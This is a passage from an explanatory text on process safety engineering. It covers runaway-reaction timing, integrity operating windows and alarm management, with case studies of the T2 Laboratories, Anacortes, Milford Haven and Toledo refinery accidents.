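In all three simulations, the time from alarm to limit was well below the recommended minimum, even though the pressure limit is almost six times the alarm setting. Akintoye and Harrow concluded that the alarms could not count as independent layers of protection. The alarms could still be useful, but the company could not rely on the operator to prevent the accident.

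Moving the alarms closer to normal operation would help some more than others. If the rates stayed constant, a pressure alarm at the normal value of 0.6 barg would give only 7% more time than one at 0.9 barg, and it would sound all the time. Nearly all the margin is already beyond the 0.9 barg alarm, so only a slower pressure rise or an automatic response would help much. For the sump, an alarm at 30% instead of 20% would give two thirds more time if it had its own sensor. An alarm connected to the faulty transmitter might not sound at all.

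### When the reaction feeds itself

The formula assumes a steady rate of change. In a runaway the rate keeps increasing, so dividing the gap by the present rate greatly overestimates the time available.

Engineers instead estimate the time to maximum rate, which is how long a batch with no cooling takes to reach the peak of its runaway:

time to maximum rate ≈ (RT² ÷ E) ÷ self-heating rate

Here T is the absolute temperature in kelvin (°C plus 273), R is the gas constant, 8.314 joules per mole per kelvin, and E is the activation energy, which determines how strongly the reaction rate depends on temperature. The self-heating rate is how fast the batch is warming at T. The quantity RT²/E is the temperature rise that multiplies the reaction rate by about 2.7. The formula comes from adding up the time the batch spends at each successive degree. Since each degree passes more quickly than the last,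 the total time is finite, and the batch spends most of it near the starting temperature.

For illustrative values of E = 100 kJ/mol, T = 400 K (127 °C) and a self-heating rate of 0.1 K a minute, RT²/E is 13.3 K and the time to maximum rate is about 133 minutes. The reaction rate doubles about every 9 K, close to HSE's rough rule of 10 °C. At higher temperatures, the same reaction has the following times to maximum rate.

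| Temperature | Self-heating rate | Time to maximum rate |
|---|---|---|
| 127 °C | 0.10 K/min | 133 min |
| 140 °C | 0.26 K/min | 55 min |
| 153 °C | 0.63 K/min | 24 min |
| 166 °C | 1.45 K/min | 11 min |

Each step in the table is 13 K, but the first takes over an hour and the last takes 13 minutes. Suppose harm begins at 166 °C and the alarm is at 127 °C. The constant-rate formula gives six and a half hours between the two, but the batch would reach 166 °C in about two hours.

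A rule such as "alarm 20 °C below the limit" therefore means little for a reactive batch without the batch's heating rate at the alarm temperature. Some companies choose the time first. They find the temperature at which the time to maximum rate is 24 hours (about 96 °C for this reaction) and use it as the maximum process temperature.

The formula is approximate. It assumes that the batch loses no heat, which is nearly true of a large vessel whose cooling has failed, and it ignores the consumption of the ingredients. It also assumes a single reaction. If a second, faster reaction starts as the temperature rises, the actual time is shorter than the formula gives.

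The same reasoning determines the analytical limit in the earlier example. Suppose the reactor's safe limit is 150 °C, the cooling has failed, and the batch is heating at 1 °C a minute when it reaches 135 °C. The heating rate doubles every 10 °C. If the chemical that stops the reaction takes 5 minutes to work, the temperature rises by about 6 °C and peaks at 141 °C. With a 10-minute delay, it rises by 17 °C and passes the safe limit. With a 15-minute delay, the runaway is over before the chemical works. If the company expects the 10-minute delay, it has to start the injection at a lower temperature, which lowers both the analytical limit and the setpoint.

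### T2 Laboratories

T2 made a petrol additive in a single 2,450-gallon (about 9,300-litre) reactor. In the first of three steps, molten sodium reacted with an organic compound in a solvent called diglyme, at about 177 °C according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. When investigators tested T2's recipe in small insulated cells, they found that the sodium also reacted with the solvent, and that this second reaction became violent above about 199 °C, which left a margin of only 22 °C.

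The usable margin was even smaller. Operators heated the batch to start the reaction, turned off the heat at about 149 °C and let the reaction warm the batch further. The procedure called for cooling only at about 182 °C. If the cooling did not work, the operator would find out with 17 °C of margin left and the reaction still heating the batch. On the day of the explosion, the operator probably started the cooling, but the temperature kept rising.

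In the cells, the second reaction raised the temperature by up to 1,300 °C a minute and the pressure by up to 32,000 psi a minute. T2's reactor was rated for 600 psig and had a bursting disk, which employees said was set at 400 psig. At the peak rate, the pressure would climb from 400 to 600 psig in less than half a second.

The investigators concluded that once the second reaction had begun, a relief device of any size set at 400 psig was unlikely to save the reactor. A disk set at 75 psig probably would have saved it, because it would have opened during the first reaction, when some of the ingredients and solvent could still boil off and carry heat away. Basing the disk's set pressure on the vessel's rating was a mistake, because the reaction could no longer be controlled by the time the pressure approached that rating.

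T2's owners probably did not know about the second reaction. One of them, a chemist, had run about 110 test batches in a one-litre glass reactor, which sometimes needed heating but never cooling. T2's steel reactor was 9,300 times larger and had about 1/21 as much wall area per litre, so it retained heat that the glass reactor lost easily. He reported that his tests never went above 193 °C, about 6 °C short of the second reaction.

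Three of the first ten full-scale batches heated up unexpectedly, and T2 responded by adjusting the recipe and the cooling. One of its design consultants had identified the need for a HAZOP, but the investigators found no evidence that T2 ever did one. The Board thinks a HAZOP would probably have led to proper tests of the reaction and of the limits of the cooling and relief systems.

In 2005 T2 increased its batch size by a third, so a batch could release about a third more heat into the same cooling jacket. Even if T2's limits had been correct, it would have needed to recalculate them, but it left no record of further analysis.

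## Integrity operating windows, the limits against slow damage

If operators bring an overheated batch back to 110 °C before it runs away, the reactor is usually undamaged. But hours at high temperature use up part of the steel's life, and that loss remains after the temperature returns to normal. A limit on the current temperature is not enough for this kind of damage, because the harm also depends on how long the steel has spent at each temperature.

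Refineries deal with several forms of slow damage. Corrosion thins a wall as chemicals in the process react with the metal. Creep slowly stretches metal under stress at high temperature and eventually cracks it. In high temperature hydrogen attack, hydrogen enters the steel and reacts with the carbon that gives it strength. Any of these can go on for years while every gauge in the control room reads normal.

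The main guidance on integrity operating windows, the limits against slow damage, comes from the American Petroleum Institute (API), a trade association that publishes equipment standards. Its Recommended Practice 584 first appeared in 2014, and the current edition is *Integrity Operating Windows* (2021). Davis's *Implementing an 'Integrity Operating Window' Program* summarises the definition of a window as a set of limits on process variables that can affect the equipment if the process operates outside those limits for a predetermined length of time.

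Steel still suffers damage when a plant operates within its windows. According to the trade publication Inspectioneering, this damage should be predictable, though not necessarily slow. A company may accept that a pipe gets a little thinner every year, as long as it knows the rate and replaces the pipe in time. Jerold Danis, a corrosion consultant writing in an AIChE magazine (2020), explains that risk-based inspection plans rest on assumptions about operating conditions, and that staying within the windows keeps those assumptions valid for the period the plan covers. That period lasts until the end of the operating run after the next planned shutdown.

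### Three levels

Recommended Practice 584 divides the limits into three levels. The table combines the descriptions by Davis, Danis and Inspectioneering.

| Level | Time for damage to matter | Example | Signal | Who responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Hours to days | Acidic water at the top of a crude oil column | Alarm in the control room | Operator, at once |
| Standard | Weeks to months, or until the next planned shutdown | More sulphur in oil hotter than 500 °F (260 °C) | Alert to operators and a corrosion or reliability specialist | Operator, within a stated time, with the specialist |
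| Informational | Long term | More nitrogen in the feed, which can lead to corrosive salts | Report or email | Specialist |

When the water is acidic, Danis suggests that the operator check the neutraliser injection pump, then add more neutraliser or wash water. Inspectors may have to look for corrosion afterwards, because correcting the acidity does not restore corroded metal. Hall (2024), in *Managing an IOW Implementation Program from Development to Sustainment*, likewise wants an engineer to assess whether equipment that has crossed a critical limit is still fit for service.

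At the informational level, operators often cannot control the variable. Their main duty is to tell the specialist whenever the variable crosses a limit, according to the standard as quoted in *Using Rolling Averages for IOW "Informational" Monitoring* (Gysbers, 2017). The specialist may then change the frequency or method of inspection.

Sources that define the levels differently can put the same hazard at different levels. Inspectioneering sorts limits by how fast damage follows. Davis also ranks them by risk, so a high-risk event gets a critical limit and a low-risk event an informational one. Cracking that takes thirty years and ends in an explosion ranks low by speed but may rank high by risk. Inspenet's *Asset Integrity! Integrity Operation Scenario (IOW) API RP 584* partly addresses this by noting that a standard limit may need an alarm when the equipment is highly critical.

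### How much life an overheated tube loses

*99 Diseases of Pressure Equipment* (Reynolds, 2005) gives the example of a tube that carries oil through a furnace. The tube has a standard limit of 850 °F (454 °C), above which the operator adjusts the burners to bring the temperature down. The critical limit is 900 °F (482 °C), at which the operator has to start shutting down the furnace if they cannot bring the temperature under control.

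Engineers can estimate what an excursion between or beyond these limits costs. One of the two common methods is the Larson-Miller formula, which Inspectioneering Journal (2019) identifies as the method in API's standard for furnace tubes:

P = T × (C + log₁₀ t)

Here T is the absolute temperature in degrees Rankine (°F plus 460), t is the time to failure in hours, and C is a constant for the material, often about 20. At a given stress, P is the same at every temperature, so engineers can use a known life at one temperature to calculate the life at another.

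Suppose the tube would last 100,000 hours, or about eleven years, at a steady 850 °F. Then P = 1,310 × (20 + 5) = 32,750. At 900 °F, 32,750 ÷ 1,360 is 24.08. Subtracting 20 leaves 4.08, so the tube would last 10^4.08 hours, or about 12,000. The other rows are calculated the same way.

| Tube temperature | Life at that temperature | Life used in one day | Time to use 1% of life |
|---|---|---|---|
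| 850 °F | 100,000 h | 0.02% | 6 weeks |
| 875 °F | 34,000 h | 0.07% | 2 weeks |
| 900 °F | 12,000 h | 0.2% | 5 days |
| 950 °F | 1,700 h | 1.4% | 17 hours |
| 1,000 °F | 270 h | 9% | 3 hours |

Reynolds reports that in certain temperature ranges, running 25 °F over the design limit can halve a tube's theoretical life. With these values, the formula gives a larger drop, to about a third. He also writes that a tube can rupture in 100 to 1,000 hours if it gets far too hot, such as at a local hot spot, which corresponds to about 965–1,030 °F in the example.

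The last column shows why operators can have days to respond at the standard limit but not at the critical limit. A day at exactly 900 °F uses little of the tube's life. But an operator who cannot bring the temperature down from 900 °F cannot be sure it will stay there, and at 1,000 °F each hour uses about as much of the tube's life as two weeks at 850 °F.

When a tube's temperature varies, engineers estimate how much of its life has been used by dividing the time spent at each temperature by the tube's life at that temperature and adding the fractions. This is called Robinson's rule. If the tube spends 7,760 hours of a year at 850 °F, 900 hours at 875 °F and 100 hours at 900 °F, it uses 7.8% + 2.6% + 0.8%, or about 11%, of its life, compared with 9% if it had stayed at 850 °F. Lindblade, Ray and colleagues at ExxonMobil describe the same kind of sum for real tubes, using records of thickness,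 metal temperature, pressure and operating cycles.

Long, mild excursions can do more damage than short, severe ones. One day at 950 °F uses 1.4% of the tube's life, while a full year at 875 °F uses 26%. An alarm at 900 °F would sound only in the first case.

The calculation depends on an accurate temperature record. If a thermometer reads 25 °F low, the calculation misses two thirds of the damage, and hot spots may form where there is no thermometer. Inspectioneering Journal therefore lists inspection and material testing alongside calculation. Inspectors usually check furnace tubes with a ring gauge that no longer fits over a tube once it has bulged by 1–3%, but Reynolds warns that some cast alloys may barely bulge before they fail.

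An oxide layer forms on the inside of boiler tubes and grows faster when the metal is hotter, so its thickness is a rough record of past temperatures. Inspectioneering's *Oxide Scale Approach in Metal Temperature Estimation for Boiler Tubes* (2024) describes how operators can measure this thickness to look for past overheating and estimate the tube's remaining life.

### Limits on time and on rate of change

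Temperature changes can damage equipment even when every temperature reached is acceptable. When one part of a heat exchanger warms faster than another, the parts expand unequally and strain the metal. Repeated strain causes fatigue cracks, so the damage depends on the number and severity of the changes.

ALPEMA, the manufacturers' association for brazed aluminium heat exchangers, has published a table of windows for this equipment, which many gas plants use at very low temperatures. The table, *Integrity Operating Window (IOW) for Brazed Aluminium Plate Fin Heat Exchangers*, gives how long operation may stay outside each limit before someone has to respond. Some of the entries are below.

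| Limit | Time allowed outside | Response | Responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup, shutdown or trip: under 60 °C an hour | 1 hour | Stop opening the flow valve, or throttle it | Operator |
| Startup, shutdown or trip: under 5 °C a minute | 5 minutes | Same | Operator |
| Steady running: under 1 °C a minute | 30 minutes | Tune the controllers, throttle the inlet valve | Operator |
| Pressure drop: under twice the allowable value | 1 week | Find the cause, then clear ice or clean | Engineer |
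| No fluids corrosive to aluminium | 1 month | Correct the fluid or install treatment | Engineer |

Both startup limits apply at once, so a stream that warms at 4 °C a minute stays within the per-minute limit but uses the whole hour's allowance of 60 °C in 15 minutes. In steady running the limit is 1 °C a minute, which is effectively the same hourly rate but with no allowance for short bursts. ALPEMA treats temperature changes in steady running as frequent events, and frequent strain has to be milder if the metal is to last as long.

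ALPEMA classes all of its limits as standard, though it notes a case for a level between standard and critical. Integrity operating windows also don't cover some fast damage. According to API, companies typically control certain damage from short, unexpected upsets, such as brittle fracture during a vessel's water pressure test, through material choice, design and procedures.

### The Anacortes rupture

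These windows depend on someone knowing which conditions are safe. On 2 April 2010, a heat exchanger burst at Tesoro's refinery in Anacortes, Washington. Hydrogen and naphtha, a light petroleum liquid, escaped at more than 500 °F and caught fire, killing seven employees. *Catastrophic Rupture of Heat Exchanger* (2014), the CSB's investigation report, attributes the rupture to hydrogen attack that had weakened the carbon steel over a long period.

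Hydrogen attack begins when hydrogen gas splits into single atoms at the hot steel surface. The atoms are small enough to move through the metal, where they react with carbon to form methane. Methane molecules are too large to escape, so their pressure builds inside the steel and opens tiny fissures, which join into cracks. The loss of carbon weakens the steel further.

The industry's limits against this damage are the Nelson curves, which API publishes in Recommended Practice 941. George Nelson drew the first ones in 1949. Each curve shows the maximum temperature for one type of steel at each hydrogen partial pressure, which is the part of the total pressure that the hydrogen contributes. Attack is possible above the curve, and engineers expected none below it. API's committee based the curves on experience, drawing each one beneath the failures that companies had reported.

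In CSB's computer model, the part of the exchanger that ruptured had operated below the curve for carbon steel. Investigators found damage even in a region that was up to 120 °F below the curve in the model. These temperatures are estimates, since Tesoro had few measurements and CSB had to assume how deposits were distributed inside the exchanger. But CSB also learned of at least eight other recent refinery incidents in which hydrogen attack had reportedly occurred below the curve. API's own 2008 technical report had cautioned against expecting a simple boundary between safe and unsafe conditions.

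Tesoro also did not know how close to the curve it was running. The unit had six exchangers in two parallel rows of three, with no thermometers between the exchangers in each row. The only direct evidence of the temperature entering the middle exchangers was a single surface reading of 455 °F from 1998. Corrosion reviews relied mainly on the design figures, although modifications had raised the unit's rated capacity by 64% since 1972.

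Tesoro's procedures required an inspection for hydrogen attack if equipment operated within 25 °F or 25 psia (pounds per square inch absolute) of the curve. CSB estimates that the hottest section at times ran above the curve, so measuring its temperature and pressure should have triggered an inspection. That section had a stainless steel lining, which probably protected it, and the rupture happened in the unlined steel next to it and beyond. An inspection might have missed the damage, because the fissures are microscopic at first and occurred only near the welds.

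The faster limits gave no warning of the rupture. The row's outlet temperature rose by about 75 °F in three minutes just before it, but earlier startups had produced similar rises. The exchanger stayed below its design temperature of 650 °F, and the relief valve did not open because the pressure never reached its setting. CSB concluded that accumulated cracking caused the rupture and that the temperature rise probably determined its timing. The corresponding exchanger in the other row, which did not burst, had a crack that ran more than halfway around it and more than a third of the way through the wall.

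### What the industry changed

The 2016 edition of API's *Steels for Hydrogen Service at Elevated Temperatures and Pressures in Petroleum Refineries* added a separate, lower curve for welded carbon steel that has not been heat-treated after welding, the kind that failed at Anacortes. It reports 13 new failures below the old carbon steel curve. API had earlier withdrawn the curve for a steel containing half a percent of molybdenum, after several failures below it.

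This fell short of CSB's request for minimum requirements in place of recommendations, checks of actual operating conditions, and a ban on carbon steel above 400 °F and 50 psia of hydrogen. In July 2016 CSB closed the recommendation as "Unacceptable Action", objecting that the new curve still permits conditions in which the Anacortes exchanger suffered severe damage. Robert Steinberg of the refiner Motiva puts the new curve about 50 °F below the old one. On CSB's estimate, the coolest damaged steel at Anacortes would then still lie about 70 °F below the new curve, which supports the objection.

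Refiners responded by adding margins and measurements. In *Question 15*, a 2019 exchange among refining specialists, Rydberg describes how CITGO's Lemont refinery examined the temperature history of any equipment that operated above 350 °F, and replaced all its vessels made of the molybdenum steel rather than rely on uncertain inspections. Steinberg said in the same exchange that many refiners stay at least 50 °F below the curve. Companies added thermometers and alarms to equipment that operated close to the new curve, and in a few cases they needed a more resistant steel. Tesoro upgraded the materials of its replacement exchangers and added instruments to monitor each one.

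A further revision would make the curves depend on time in service. Sutton reports in *Reassessing Equipment in High-Temperature Hydrogen Service Using the New Time-Dependent Nelson Curves* that the 2016 curve corresponds to failure after roughly 20 years for steel with average properties. The Anacortes exchanger was almost 40 years old, which may partly explain why it failed in the supposedly safe region. Sutton's consultancy helped develop the new curves and sells assessments that use them, so it has an interest in the change. He says that other organisations have since confirmed the 20-year figure.

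Sutton describes three curves for equipment of a given age. The middle curve represents steel with poor properties, and the highest represents average steel. Below the lowest curve, engineers expect no meaningful damage and only need to check occasionally that conditions have not changed. Between the lowest and middle curves, they track temperature and hydrogen pressure and consider inspecting once half the predicted life has passed. Between the middle and highest curves, they inspect, set integrity operating windows and keep to them. Above the highest curve, they model the damage in detail, inspect at regular intervals and consider replacing the equipment.

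The next edition of API's guidance is expected to contain only the middle set of curves, because API intends it for choosing materials for new equipment. Sutton says the edition has completed committee balloting. Engineers assessing old equipment will need another source, and API's fitness-for-service standard does not yet have formal guidance on hydrogen attack.

### Why programmes fail

Hall, a consultant, observes that companies that define windows often do not go on to set up full management programmes, and that they fail to sustain those they do start. Reynolds (2020), in *Potholes on the Road to IOW Implementation*, reports pitfalls in creating the limits, introducing them in the plant and maintaining them. These are consultants' impressions, without counts of how many programmes fail. API evidently regards the problem as real, since it added an annex on barriers to implementation in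 its 2021 edition.

Informational limits are the easiest to neglect. Gysbers reports that in many of the failures he helped investigate, a gradual drift in operating conditions had sped up the damage. Yet plant staff, he says, argue that there is no point in monitoring a variable they cannot control, or that its limit will produce too many meaningless warnings. He recommends comparing a rolling average with the limit, which filters out brief fluctuations but still shows a lasting change.

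Another obstacle is that a single unit can produce more readings than anyone will look at. Danis therefore recommends reporting critical and standard limits only when the data cross them or trend towards doing so, and reviewing all the windows at least quarterly. Many readings also come from laboratory samples, which cost money. He suggests taking about a dozen samples to establish what is normal for a variable, and sampling for at least two years before considering doing it less often.

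Someone also has to be responsible for the work. Danis recommends a senior manager as sponsor, one person whose main job is to run the programme across the site, and a steward for each unit. He thinks an informal conversation with the successor is not enough when one of them leaves. Davis adds that the people responsible for equipment may not hear about a change in the process, such as a switch to crude oil with more sulphur, and may keep using inspection intervals that suited the previous conditions.

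If inspectors find no damage during a planned shutdown, managers may also want to drop some of the windows to save effort. Danis advises them to consult everyone involved first, since the windows may be the reason there was no damage.

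## Alarms and the time an operator needs

Specialists often have weeks to respond when a variable leaves its integrity operating window. When a reactor overheats, the operator may have a few minutes, so the company has to decide beforehand what the operator should do.

The International Society of Automation (ISA) defines an alarm as an audible or visible means of indicating an abnormal condition "requiring a timely response" (Fialkowski, Garcia and Sands, *Getting the most from your safety alarms*). A signal that needs no action from the operator is not an alarm under this definition. A pump starting up, for example, may be worth recording, but it does not need a sound in the control room. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), the fourth edition of EEMUA 191, classes such signals separately as alerts, events and prompts.

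Unnecessary alarms use up operators' limited attention. The ASM Consortium, an industry group quoted in CSB's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), estimates that people can analyse and react to at most about 10 alarms in any 10 minutes.

Mahoney and colleagues describe a tank that fills slowly over several days until an operator drains it. The operator uses the high-level alarm as a reminder, so it sounds during normal operation. Mahoney and colleagues would turn the reminder into an alert and put a real alarm at a higher level, but many control systems cannot do this.

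### Deciding which alarms to keep

Companies choose their alarms through a review called rationalisation, which is part of both the American standard, ISA-18.2, and its international counterpart, IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2023). According to Akintoye and Harrow, the team typically includes operators and process, control and safety engineers. They check whether each proposed alarm meets the company's definition of an alarm, then document its cause, its consequence, the operator's action and the time available to take it. They also choose its priority and setpoint.

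For the batch reactor, the record for a low cooling-water flow alarm might look like this. The entries are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Cause | The strainer clogs or the pump stops |
| Consequence if nobody acts | The batch overheats and the trip ruins it; if the trip fails, the vessel may burst |
| Operator action | Start the spare pump; if the flow stays low, send someone to switch to the spare strainer |
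| Time available | About an hour before the trip, if all cooling stops at 110 °C |
| Priority | Medium, because the consequence is severe but the time is long |
| Setpoint | Just below the lowest flow in normal running |

If the team cannot specify what the operator should do in response to an alarm, it should remove the alarm or change it into another kind of signal. ISA-18.2 gives the example of an alarm that could move to another system because the operator's only response is to pass information to someone else.

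Akintoye and Harrow set alarm priorities by combining a score for the severity of the consequence with the process safety time. In this example, high batch temperature would get a higher priority than low water flow because the consequence is the same but the operator has less time.

### What takes up the time

Suppose the batch reaches 120 °C and the high-temperature alarm sounds. The operator takes one minute to notice it, five to understand that the strainer has clogged, and two to decide to switch strainers. A colleague outside then takes ten minutes to get there and make the switch. The whole response takes 18 minutes, and the cooling water still needs time to bring the temperature down.

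The time an operator takes to understand the problem is the hardest part of the response to predict. A hot batch could mean a stopped pump, a stuck valve, too much of an ingredient or a faulty thermometer. A low-flow alarm immediately rules out some of these causes, which is another reason to have one.

*Can Your Operators Respond Quickly Enough to Safety Alarms?*, a paper on AIChE's website, notes that a disproportionate share of process safety incidents have occurred when the required actions were taken too late or not as planned. It recommends defining the action and the response time, then checking that operators can achieve them.

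### Too close or too far out

The table shows how long the operator has between the alarm and the trip at 131 °C for different alarm setpoints. It assumes that all cooling has stopped and uses the earlier invented figures, in which the batch heats at 1 °C a minute at 135 °C and the rate doubles every 10 °C.

| Alarm setpoint | Time until the trip |
|---|---|
| 115 °C | 39 min |
| 120 °C | 22 min |
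| 125 °C | 10 min |
| 128 °C | 4 min |

An alarm at 115 °C would give the most time but would sound during many ordinary batches, since the normal range extends to 120 °C. An alarm at 125 °C would rarely sound without reason but would leave too little time for the 18-minute response above. The best choice is 120 °C, though it leaves only four minutes to spare.

Companies tend to notice alarm limits that are too close to normal operation, because the alarms sound constantly, but limits that are too far out never appear in alarm reports. Mahoney and colleagues found that often 10–30% of a plant's alarm limits are far outside its operating history. They argue that most of these could be moved closer to normal operation, giving the operator more time to respond. A few are reasonable, such as a limit on the pressure drop across a filter that staff would normally change only at a shutdown.

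Moving the setpoint is not always the right way to stop a nuisance alarm. In another of their examples, a temperature alarm on a reactor bypass pipe was almost permanently active, and operators had ignored it for years. It was there partly to prevent reactants from condensing when the bypass opened. The limit was correct, but the plant could not keep the pipe warm enough, and the review revealed a vital maintenance problem.

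Some nuisance alarms come from small fluctuations around the setpoint. NIH's *Alarm Management* (2022), a bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health, distinguishes chattering alarms, which repeat rapidly, from fleeting ones, which sound and clear within a very short time. Engineers have two simple remedies for these:

- A deadband keeps the alarm active until the variable has moved some distance back past the setpoint. With a 2 °C deadband, an alarm at 120 °C clears only when the batch cools to 118 °C, so a reading that wavers between 119.5 and 120.5 °C causes one alarm instead of many.
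- A delay requires the variable to stay past the setpoint for a set time before the alarm sounds, or back inside it before the alarm clears.

A delay before the alarm sounds uses up some of the operator's time, whereas the deadband does not slow the first warning. A 30-second delay hardly matters if the operator has 22 minutes, but it matters a lot on a compressor that can fail within a minute.

### How much protection an operator adds

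Safety engineers usually apply the one-in-ten failure rate from the first section, so they count an operator's response to an alarm as reducing the risk by a factor of ten. According to Fialkowski and colleagues, a well-designed safety alarm with its own display could reduce the risk by a factor of up to 100, but this is difficult to achieve. The standard IEC 61511 gives a failure probability of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 for a trained person who is not under stress, and between 1 in 2 and certain failure for someone who is. Safety alarms are likely to sound during emergencies, when the estimate for people under stress may be more accurate.

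The equipment also limits how much risk reduction a company can claim for an alarm. Most alarms run on the same computer that controls the process, so one fault can both cause the deviation and prevent the alarm. Some engineers therefore argue that IEC 61511's limit on the reliability of ordinary control systems restricts these alarms to a risk reduction factor of ten as well.

False alarms reduce the protection further. Fialkowski and colleagues argue that as the share of false alarms rises from zero towards 50%, the operator's response declines towards zero. Alarms that stay active for long periods have a similar effect. Needless automatic trips cost money, but they do not make the trip system less likely to act the next time.

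They therefore suggest that a company may have to claim no protection from its alarms if operators receive more than 12 an hour on average, or if the system spends more than 5% of its time in an alarm flood, usually defined as more than ten alarms in ten minutes. The same may apply to a company that does not measure its alarm rates.

### Recommended and measured alarm rates

ISA-18.2 recommends an average of about six alarms an hour for each operator console and treats about 12 as the most an operator can manage. It also recommends that the alarm system be in flood less than about 1% of the time. These targets should be assessed using at least 30 days of data.

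CSB published the 2022 alarm rates for one console at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio. Some of them are below.

| Period in 2022 | Alarms per hour | Share of ten-minute periods in flood |
|---|---|---|
| January | 4.9 | 0.2% |
| March | 8.1 | 1.3% |
| June (plant shut down) | 2.4 | 0.5% |
| July (startup) | 31.2 | 13.1% |
| August (restart) | 15.4 | 3.9% |
| 19 September | 9.5 | 0.7% |
| 20 September | 254.5 | 68.8% |

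The console roughly met the targets during steady operation, but alarm rates rose sharply in July and August, when the refinery was starting up and the risk of an accident was higher. By Fialkowski and colleagues' proposed criteria, the refinery could not have relied on its alarms in either month.

A monthly average can also hide a severe flood. CSB points out that 1% of a month is about seven hours, so a plant could meet the target even if one operator faced a flood for almost an entire shift. EEMUA's guide has targets for the period after a major upset. In the edition CSB quotes, which is earlier than the 2024 one, 20 to 100 alarms in ten minutes is "hard to cope with", and above 100 the operator is likely to abandon the alarm system.

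### Milford Haven, 1994

On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* concludes that an excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective.

The operators also had poor information for working out the cause. A control valve was shut while the control system indicated that it was open, and the screens gave no overview of the process. An operator could have answered every alarm correctly and still not known that the valve was shut. HSE also criticises attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

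### Toledo, 2022

The Toledo accident had similar features, and CSB's investigators reconstructed it minute by minute. On the morning of 20 September 2022, a leak forced the refinery to shut down a unit that treated naphtha. The shutdown disturbed other parts of the refinery, and by evening too much naphtha was collecting in a drum on the crude oil unit. An operator opened a valve to send some of it to a gas plant. The naphtha overfilled a tower there and flowed through a bypass pipe into the fuel gas drum, which normally supplied gas to the refinery's furnaces and boilers.

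| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:00 a.m. | The flood begins; it continues all day, apart from two ten-minute periods |
| 5:41 p.m. | An operator opens the naphtha valve |
| 6:10 p.m. | The high-level alarm on the fuel gas drum sounds |
| 6:17 p.m. | A second, higher-level alarm sounds, and an operator radios colleagues outside to check the drum |
| 6:30 p.m. | An alarm for high flow into the drum sounds 22 times in one minute |
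| 6:46 p.m. | The fatal fire occurs |
| 7:04 p.m. | The naphtha valve finally closes |

The console recorded 3,712 alarms between 6:50 a.m. and 6:49 p.m., about one every 12 seconds. From the start of the night shift at about 4:50 p.m. until the fire, operators received between 24 and 281 alarms every ten minutes. They received 55 between 6:10 and 6:17 p.m.

Draining the drum by hand may have led employees to release naphtha onto the ground, where it formed a vapour cloud that caught fire. The fire killed two outside operators, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey. More than 23,000 pounds (about ten tonnes) escaped, and the fire caused about $597 million in damage, according to CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report into Fatal 2022 Fire*.

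The first alarm on the drum sounded 36 minutes before the fire, longer than the 20 to 30 minute minimum that EEMUA recommends for a safety alarm. CSB blames the alarm flood for delays and errors during that time. The refinery also had no written instructions for a high level in this drum. Operators were used to radioing a colleague to drain a vessel whenever its level was high, and one told investigators that the level would then go away.

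Draining the drum suited the water-based liquid that usually collected there. This time the liquid was flammable and more kept arriving, so the operators needed to find its source and close the naphtha valve, as they had done during a similar overflow in 2019. I would not rank the seven-minute delay at 6:10 above this response as a cause, because a faster call would probably have sent the same people to drain the same drum. The alarm flood may still explain why nobody in the control room traced the naphtha back to the valve.

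### Ways to reduce a flood, and their risks

Prioritisation makes the most urgent alarms stand out by colour or sound. At Toledo, the drum's high-level alarm had high priority and its own colour, yet seven minutes passed before anyone radioed about it. The CSB concludes that prioritisation can fail when an operator is overwhelmed.

Deadbands and delays remove repeated alarms. Between 5:30 and 6:45 p.m., the Toledo console received 765 alarms from 203 sources, and six sources produced 47% of the alarms. The CSB concludes that deadbands and delays would have made the flood more manageable, and that the operators could then have stopped the naphtha. The first claim is more convincing than the second, because the flood would have continued even without repeats. If each of the six sources had sounded only once, about 410 alarms would have remained, or 55 every ten minutes. If all 203 sources had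 sounded only once, the operators would still have received 27 every ten minutes, well above the flood threshold.

Getting below the threshold would have required removing whole groups of alarms. ISA (2019) separates basic alarms, which have only a setpoint, delays and a deadband, from enhanced alarms, which use additional logic. One enhanced method suppresses alarms according to operating state. For example, low cooling-water flow is harmless while the batch reactor is empty for cleaning, so the control system can suppress the low-flow alarm until the next batch. But if the system still registers the vessel as empty after the next batch has started, the operator gets no alarm when the pump stops. The refinery's new alarm policy therefore allows suppression after a major event only if it cannot lead to a hazardous situation. Toledo already used some alarms of this kind in 2022, and they did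 not prevent the flood.

Operators can also suppress an alarm themselves for a limited time, which is called shelving. As the gas plant tower filled with naphtha, a Toledo operator shelved its two high-level alarms. This shortened the alarm list but removed the two alarms closest to the source of the overflow. At Toledo, shelving could last up to 12 hours, though some alarms had shorter limits and others could not be shelved.

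A first-out alarm, which EEMUA calls a first-up alarm, shows which of a group of related alarms came first. This can help the operator find the cause when a single failure trips a compressor and dozens of alarms follow within seconds. The first alarm may not come from the cause, though, because a fast sensor on a consequence can react before a slow sensor on the cause. First-out alarms would probably have helped less at Toledo, where one upset led to another over nearly 12 hours.

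An alarm can also be designed to help operators diagnose the problem. The fuel gas drum had two level instruments, one of which gave a wrong reading when the liquid was naphtha. The two readings had disagreed in the same way during the 2019 overflow. After the fire, the refinery added an alarm that sounds when they differ by more than 10 percentage points, a gap that strongly suggests the drum contains naphtha or a similar liquid.

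The refinery now also measures alarm floods daily as well as monthly and reviews any console that exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes, according to CSB's *Status Change Summary*. CSB has closed its recommendation to the refinery on this point. CSB also asked ISA to add targets for individual floods to ISA-18.2.

Shutting the process down may be the most effective way to end an alarm flood. CSB thinks the Toledo operators could probably have coped if they had shut down the crude oil unit or circulated its contents without new feed. But the refinery had no guidance on which abnormal conditions should lead to either step, so the operators would have had to decide during the flood.

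CSB also concludes that an automatic device could have closed the naphtha valve when the level in the tower got too high. The gas plant's designers may have considered one in 2016 and dropped it because their analysis found that a relief valve was enough. CSB recommended that the refinery install engineered safeguards against overfilling that do not rely solely on people.

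## Automatic trips and relief devices

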